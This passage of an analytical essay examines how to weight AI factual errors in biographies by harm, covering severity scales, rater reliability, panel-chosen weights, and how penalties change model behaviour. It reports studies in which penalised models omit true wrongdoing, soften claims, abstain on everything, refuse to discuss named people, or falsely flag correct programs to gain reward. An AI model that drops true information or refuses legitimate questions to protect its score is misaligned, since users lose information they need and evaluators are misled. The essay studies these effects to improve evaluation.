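| Weight for an accusation | Where the weight comes from | Model C | Model D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Life-safety questions about building rules | 204 | 160 | D |
| 5 | Major translation errors | 208 | 180 | D |
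| 8 | Moderate medical harms | 214 | 210 | D |
| 10 | Critical translation errors | 218 | 230 | C |
| 24 | Severe medical harms | 246 | 370 | C |

The winner under NOHARM's weights depends on whether the raters call a false accusation moderate or severe. The benchmark counts a harm as severe only if all three raters agree, and otherwise lowers it by one grade. If one rater in every group of three considered these accusations moderate, D would win.

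A test can also cap the score instead of adding up weights. PsyInterviewee scores from 1 to 5 and caps the score at 2 for any severe error, so a long run of good replies can't make up for one terrible one. A cap on the score for a whole biography test, though, would be the same for C's 2 accusations as for D's 10. It would work better to cap the score for each biography and then average the scores.

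*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail approach. Testers looked for prejudicial errors about private people, and the safety lead then recommended whether to release the model. They judged it better than other commonly used open models and did not block the release. This suits a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't help a reader compare two models that both pass.

### Severity of error and severity of harm

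A severity scale is useful for weighting errors by harm only if it measures harm, but *ERRORQUAKE* grades answers mainly by how wrong or misleading they are. On its scale of 0 to 4, in half-point steps, an answer scores 2 if it gives someone the wrong country of origin, 3.5 if it contains a limited fabrication, and 4 if it invents a substantial part of its content.

The top grades therefore mark fabrication, so an invented prize can score the same as an invented crime. A more harmful biography could even score lower than a less harmful one. A biography that is accurate except for one invented murder might score 3.5, while one that invents an entire harmless career scores 4. *Tone Matters* (2026), a study of models that describe images, uses a similar scale from 1 to 5, on which GPT-4o mini assigns higher grades when the unsupported content is more confident and specific, whether or not it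 could hurt anyone.

ERRORQUAKE's main finding still supports reporting error severity as well as accuracy. Among 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different severity profiles. That count used scores based on human ratings, and it fell to 31 with scores from LLM judges alone.

The study summarises each model's profile with a formula from earthquake research:

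log₁₀ N = a − b × m

N is the number of errors with severity m or higher, and a reflects the total number of errors. The slope b describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse. If b is 1, errors of severity 3 or higher are a tenth as common as errors of severity 2 or higher. A smaller b means a larger share of the errors are severe.

The study's clearest example is a pair of models that both erred in 58.6% of their answers, DeepSeek V3.2 with a slope of 0.66 and Ministral 14B with 1.12. By the judges' scores, both gave about 4,260 answers per million with a severity of 3 or higher, and Ministral gave more answers of 2.5 or higher, although one would expect far more catastrophic errors from DeepSeek given its lower slope. The slopes are hard to compare because, in the study's full results, the fit covers all of DeepSeek's errors but only those of 2.5 or higher for Ministral.

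For a biography test, the number of errors at each level of harm would be easier to interpret than a slope. The slopes also depended heavily on how many grades the scale had. When the researcher merged the nine grades into five, the new ranking of models correlated at only 0.16 with the original.

### How reliably people and models label severity

ERRORQUAKE measured agreement between raters on a scale where 1 is perfect. Single LLM judges reached 0.374, compared with 0.85 for the average of three human raters. Averaging explains part of that gap, since single human raters reached 0.66 and the average of two LLM judges reached 0.545. If the judges' mistakes were independent, averaging about ten judges would raise agreement to 0.85.

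Averaging can't remove mistakes that the judges share, though, and ERRORQUAKE's judges were often too harsh. In a manual check of 340 answers that they had scored 2, a third deserved 0 or 0.5. Some of these answers were correct but included caveats, which the judges had mistaken for uncertainty. The human raters were too harsh about 14% of the time.

An overly harsh judge distorts the count of serious errors more when that count is small. If it mislabelled 1% of model C's 198 harmless errors as accusations, C's count would double from 2 to about 4. The same rate would add only about one to D's 10.

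One solution is to have models flag possible serious errors and people confirm them. In an early check of 100 answers, ERRORQUAKE's judges caught every answer that an expert graded 2.5 or higher, but most of their flags were false alarms. The published rates imply that the judges flagged 11 answers and the expert agreed with two of those flags. Checking nine false alarms takes little time, but two severe answers are far too few to show that the judges rarely miss severe errors.

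NOHARM suggests that models grade better when people have already rated the harm. Its automatic grader only has to match the actions in an answer to the physicians' list. On these matches, it agreed with physicians (0.80) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.78), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. ERRORQUAKE uses a different statistic, so its figures aren't directly comparable. Still, recognising "an invented medical qualification" should be easier for a model than deciding how much harm it does.

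Wu and colleagues report that the three physicians agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement, even though they correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm and so to weights of 1, 8 and 24. Most ratings were closer than that, and requiring severe ratings to be unanimous limits the problem somewhat. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that harm ratings are subjective and that theirs came mainly from specialists with experience of academic medical centres.

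Different groups of people can also rank the same errors differently. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* repeated an earlier experiment on mistakes in image descriptions. Participants in the earlier experiment judged mistakes about the colour of clothing most harshly and mistakes about age least harshly. The 25 university students in the new study judged mistakes about gender most harshly and mistakes about the type of clothing least harshly. The two experiments differed in language and procedure, which may explain the change. A panel that rates invented crimes and qualifications would need more than 25 people, from more varied backgrounds, and a second panel to check whether it gives similar ratings.

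### Who should set the weights

Asking a language model for the weights is convenient for testing an algorithm, but it would be a poor basis for ranking companies' products, because the companies' own models would help determine which of their errors matter. *Game of Thought* (2026), a study of how models gather information, used ChatGPT 5.2 to score diseases from 1 to 10 by how life-threatening they are and how urgently they need treatment.

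Developers shouldn't set the weights alone either, since they could choose numbers that favour their product. For example, the company behind model D would have an incentive to argue that a false accusation is only eight times as bad as a wrong date.

A panel should include people who might suffer each kind of harm: private individuals whom a model might accuse, employers and patients who might rely on a false qualification, and people in Daniel Marsh's position, who could lose work to a rival with an invented award. Lawyers and licensing bodies could tell the panel what usually happens after a false accusation or credential, but they have no special authority on how to weigh a lost job against a botched operation.

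Panel members would probably answer carelessly if asked directly for a numerical weight. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains a more concrete method from medical research, using tests for prostate cancer as an example. A doctor might be willing to perform at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. Nine of those biopsies would be unnecessary, which implies that missing the cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a panel member could say how many wrong birth years they would accept to prevent one false claim of a criminal conviction. Testers could also show people pairs of faulty biographies, ask which is worse, and calculate the weights that best fit their choices.

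Panel members will still disagree, and an average would hide that. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing medical tests across the range of reasonable preferences and choosing one that does best throughout. Evaluators should set the range before they see the results, so that nobody can adjust it to make a favourite look better. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, for example, specified in advance a range for interpreting its results, in which a missed cancer counts between about 2.3 and 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral.

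Comparing models C and D in the same way requires two weights, one for accusations and one for invented qualifications. This table shows which model scores better under each combination, with all other errors weighted at 1.

| | Qualification counts 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accusation counts 5** | D | D | D | D | D |
| **10** | C | D | D | D | D |
| **20** | C | C | C | D | D |
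| **50** | C | C | C | C | D |

If the panel had agreed beforehand that an accusation counts between 20 and 50 and an invented qualification no more than 10, C would have the lower total at every weight in those ranges. If some members thought an invented qualification could be as bad as an accusation, neither model would have the lower total across all the weights, and the testers should report that instead of ranking the models. Readers could then use the counts to choose for themselves. A council that checks every engineer's licence could give invented qualifications a low weight and choose C, while a patient who relies on a chatbot's description of surgeons would have more reason to choose D.

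## What unequal penalties would teach models to do

Developers use factuality scores to choose and train models, so the penalties in a score can change what models write as well as how they rank. If the penalty for a false accusation is far larger than for a false compliment, a model can raise its score by making fewer false accusations, but also by leaving out true ones.

### How sure a model needs to be

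Suppose a true claim earns b points, a false one costs w, and leaving the claim out earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, making the claim earns on average

p × b − (1 − p) × w.

This is above zero only when p is greater than w/(w + b). With b = 1, a model should be more than 50% sure of a claim if the penalty for an error is 1, and more than 90% sure if the penalty is 9. The NOHARM medical benchmark gives severe harms a weight of 24, which makes the threshold 96%.

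The weighted totals in the previous section give no points for true claims, so b is 0 and the threshold is 100%. A model that writes nothing therefore gets the best possible total. These totals can compare existing models, but anyone who trains a model on them needs to add a reward for true claims.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the test question. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the rule above with b = 1, so a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. They prefer a visible but arbitrary threshold to a hidden one, partly because developers would otherwise struggle to agree on the right penalty. They write that the penalty would ideally reflect real-world harm, but they consider that impractical because harm depends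 on the question, the application and the users. Average weights for broad types of claim would be a rough solution to that problem.

Their proposal sets one threshold for a whole question, which works better for a single fact, such as a birthday, than for a biography. They suggest counting an open-ended response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they think it would be natural to consider how many it contains. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is about 36%, so a model with a 75% threshold should decline to write it. Scoring each claim separately avoids this and lets testers set a higher threshold for accusations than for compliments.

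### How a biography becomes too favourable

Suppose a model loses 9 points for a false accusation, loses 1 for a false compliment, and gains 1 for any true claim. It assigns an 80% probability to Peter Lyle, an invented accountant, having a conviction for fraud, and a 60% probability to his having won a professional prize. The conviction is real, but mentioning it would score an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model leaves it out. Mentioning the prize would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model includes it.

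Now suppose the model is equally sure about 100 people's convictions and another 100 people's prizes, and that its confidence is accurate.

| | Real | Mentioned in the biographies | False among those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Prizes | 60 | 100 | 40 |

The biographies include 40 prizes that nobody won and omit all 80 real convictions. The average biography is too favourable, even though the model's confidence was well calibrated and it followed both thresholds.

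Someone who favours heavy weights for accusations could accept this, much as courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. Publishing all 100 convictions would have earned 80 points and lost 180. But under that scoring, a model that leaves out a real conviction forgoes only the point it would have earned. If a firm relies on the biography and puts Lyle in charge of its clients' money, the omission could do as much harm as an invented qualification.

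A score can include that harm by deducting m points whenever a model omits a true claim it should have made. Staying silent then loses p × m points on average, and the threshold falls to w/(w + b + m). With w = 9 and b = 1, a deduction of 3 points lowers the threshold from 90% to about 69%, so the model should mention Lyle's conviction. The deduction should vary with the harm, as the weights for errors do, because omitting a surgeon's suspension matters much more than omitting a thirty-year-old shoplifting fine.

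### Whether models follow stated penalties

These calculations assume that a model knows how likely it is to be right and acts on that knowledge. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule creates an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its true chance of success.

A later version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

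Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less response in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 and saw almost no change in how often models abstained. The models would have scored higher by acting on their own confidence reports. When the researchers applied the threshold formula to those reports, GPT-5-mini's average score on a very hard exam rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B did respond to instructed thresholds, but it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have.

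A model can also abstain often without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models at a threshold of 75%. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A tester therefore can't conclude that a model is weighing its evidence against the penalty just because it makes few accusations.

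Most of these models are small or date from 2025, and newer ones may comply better. But on this evidence, harm weights that appear only in a test's instructions would not work reliably.

### What training on the penalties does

Penalties change behaviour much more when developers train models on them. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) rewarded a small model for correct answers to difficult maths problems and penalised wrong ones, with a separate training run for each penalty. With no penalty, the model got 11.4% of the problems wrong and nearly all the rest right. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% and left 87.6% correct, almost as many as with no penalty. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. Compared with no penalty, it lost roughly three correct answers for every wrong one it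 avoided.

In the same study, a model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how this can happen even when a model could answer many of the questions correctly. Training that discourages answers to hard questions can also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. A model that almost never answers rarely gets the points that would train it to answer again. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull also weakens as answers become rare.

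Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a small model using questions it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, although it still got 94% to 97% of the questions right when they forced it to answer. When they removed the rewards for hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

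According to their analysis, the collapse happens only if answering everything would lose points on average. Unequal penalties could make this true of accusations alone. If 80% of a model's compliments and 80% of its accusations are right, each compliment earns an average of 0.6 points at a penalty of 1, while each accusation loses an average of 1 point at a penalty of 9. Training might then teach the model to drop all accusations, including high-confidence ones, and keep the compliments. Nobody appears to have tested this on biographies.

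A single model may also struggle to apply several thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, and it adjusted in the right direction but only weakly. Moon trained a model on thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tried others. It answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, but 31% at the stricter threshold of 50%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, consistently answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. A biography with unequal weights is harder still because it requires a different threshold for each sentence, whereas a rule like "never mention crimes" is much simpler to learn.

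Training may not apply the weight the developers chose. One common method samples several answers to the same question and scales their rewards by how much they vary. Che and colleagues show that if all but one of the answers in a group are abstentions, this scaling cancels out the size of the penalty. A penalty of 9 then works like a penalty of 1, and the threshold falls to 50%. Accusations may be rare enough for their penalties to be affected similarly, although the other claims in a biography would complicate the scaling.

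Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and applying the threshold only after training. A developer could have a model draft every claim about Lyle, then delete accusations below 90% confidence and compliments below 50%. This avoids the collapse, but it depends on accurate confidence reports. When Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set, the result was worse than abstaining on every question. Even if the confidence reports were accurate, the filter would delete Lyle's conviction and keep his prize because accusations have a higher threshold.

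### Do models already leave out wrongdoing?

No study appears to have trained a model with heavier penalties for accusations and then checked which true accusations it stopped making. The closest evidence is Noels and colleagues' study of political figures, in which GPT-4o sometimes left out crimes that most other models mentioned. The researchers separated open refusals, which made up 3.3% of all replies, from silent omissions. Models typically did one but not the other, so counting only refusals would miss some of the models that leave things out.

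A penalty may not have caused these omissions. The researchers note that it is often impossible to tell whether an omission is deliberate, and a model may not have known about the crime. They also had no independent list of what each description should contain, so they treated a fact as expected if enough models mentioned it. A crime that every model left out would not have counted as an omission. GPT-4o's reluctance to agree with attacks on world leaders is consistent with caution about accusations, but those attacks were false, so a preference for accuracy could also explain it.

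Research on medical advice illustrates why omissions need a score. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues found that omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed, accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in models' advice. Their strict grader often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it. The figure doesn't measure how often biographies omit convictions, but it shows how much harm an evaluation can miss if it checks only what a model wrote.

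Softening is harder to detect than omission. A model could replace "a court convicted Lyle of fraud" with "Lyle faced legal questions", which is true but gives a client little information. Hedging can express uncertainty honestly, but "Lyle may have a conviction for fraud" could drive away Lyle's clients even if he is innocent. Scoring should therefore count a hedged accusation as an accusation, perhaps with a lower weight if fewer readers would believe it.

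### Refusing to discuss named people

The simplest way to avoid false accusations is to refuse to discuss named people. FActScore leaves abstentions out of its average, so a model can improve its score by declining whenever a name looks difficult.

Refusal is often right for private individuals. If ChatGPT had declined to say who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was, it would not have called him a murderer, and few people would have lost useful information. Refusing to discuss Brian Hood would protect him from the false bribery story, but it would also hide his part in exposing the scandal. If a chatbot won't discuss any surgeon, a patient can't use it to learn about a surgeon's suspensions or qualifications.

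Wu and colleagues measured the equivalent in medicine by scoring an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing. This adviser risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst of the main models they tested. Giving no answer is probably less dangerous in a biography, because the reader knows the answer is missing and can look elsewhere. Someone who reads a pleasant biography of Lyle that omits the conviction has no warning that anything is missing.

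If a model declines to discuss people mainly when it has found something damaging about them, users may also learn to treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. They would then suspect some people whom the model had merely confused with a criminal.

### Possible remedies

**Scoring coverage.** Testers could list the documented damaging facts about each subject and penalize a model for leaving them out, as the m in the formula does. NOHARM's main score similarly combines how much of a model's advice is appropriate with how much of the necessary advice it includes. Doctors can largely agree on what a patient needs, but people disagree about which parts of someone's past belong in a biography. James Keene's conviction was expunged, for example, and a test shouldn't reward a model for repeating it to everyone who looks him up. Testers would need to settle such cases before seeing any answers.

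Too large a penalty for omissions would also encourage false accusations. With w = 9 and b = 1, a penalty of 90 for each omission lowers the threshold to 9%, so a model can score better by accusing Lyle of fraud even if he is probably innocent. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports a similar effect in two models trained to find faulty programs. The models earned points for reporting a bug only if they gave an input that made the program fail, but they could call a program correct without proof. When reporting a bug in a faulty program earned about three times as many points on average as calling it correct, both models learned to call about half of the correct programs buggy. When it earned twice as many, they judged correct programs about as well as before training. A biography test should therefore include many people with no record of wrongdoing, so that indiscriminate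 accusations lose points.

A test could give credit for a serious accusation only if the model cites a court record or reliable news report supporting it. The model could then report Lyle's conviction after finding the judgment, but not on 80% confidence alone. Someone would still have to open each source, because models have invented citations, and a real article may be about another person with the same name, as happened to Ashley MacIsaac. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess when it finds nothing conclusive. The requirement would also hide true wrongdoing that appears only in paper records or behind a paywall. It should cover professional qualifications as well as accusations, or it wouldn't catch invented degrees.

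**Capping abstention.** Testers could limit how many people a model may decline to discuss, or deduct points if it declines above a certain rate. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a similar method for training models that search the web. The method reduces the reward for refusing when a model refuses too often across a batch of questions. The right limit depends on who is in the test. If 30 of 100 subjects are private people about whom the model has no information, a 10% cap forces it to write about at least 20 of them, and it will probably invent details. A cap that applied only to people with ample public records would avoid this, but a model could still meet it by writing about Lyle and leaving out the fraud.
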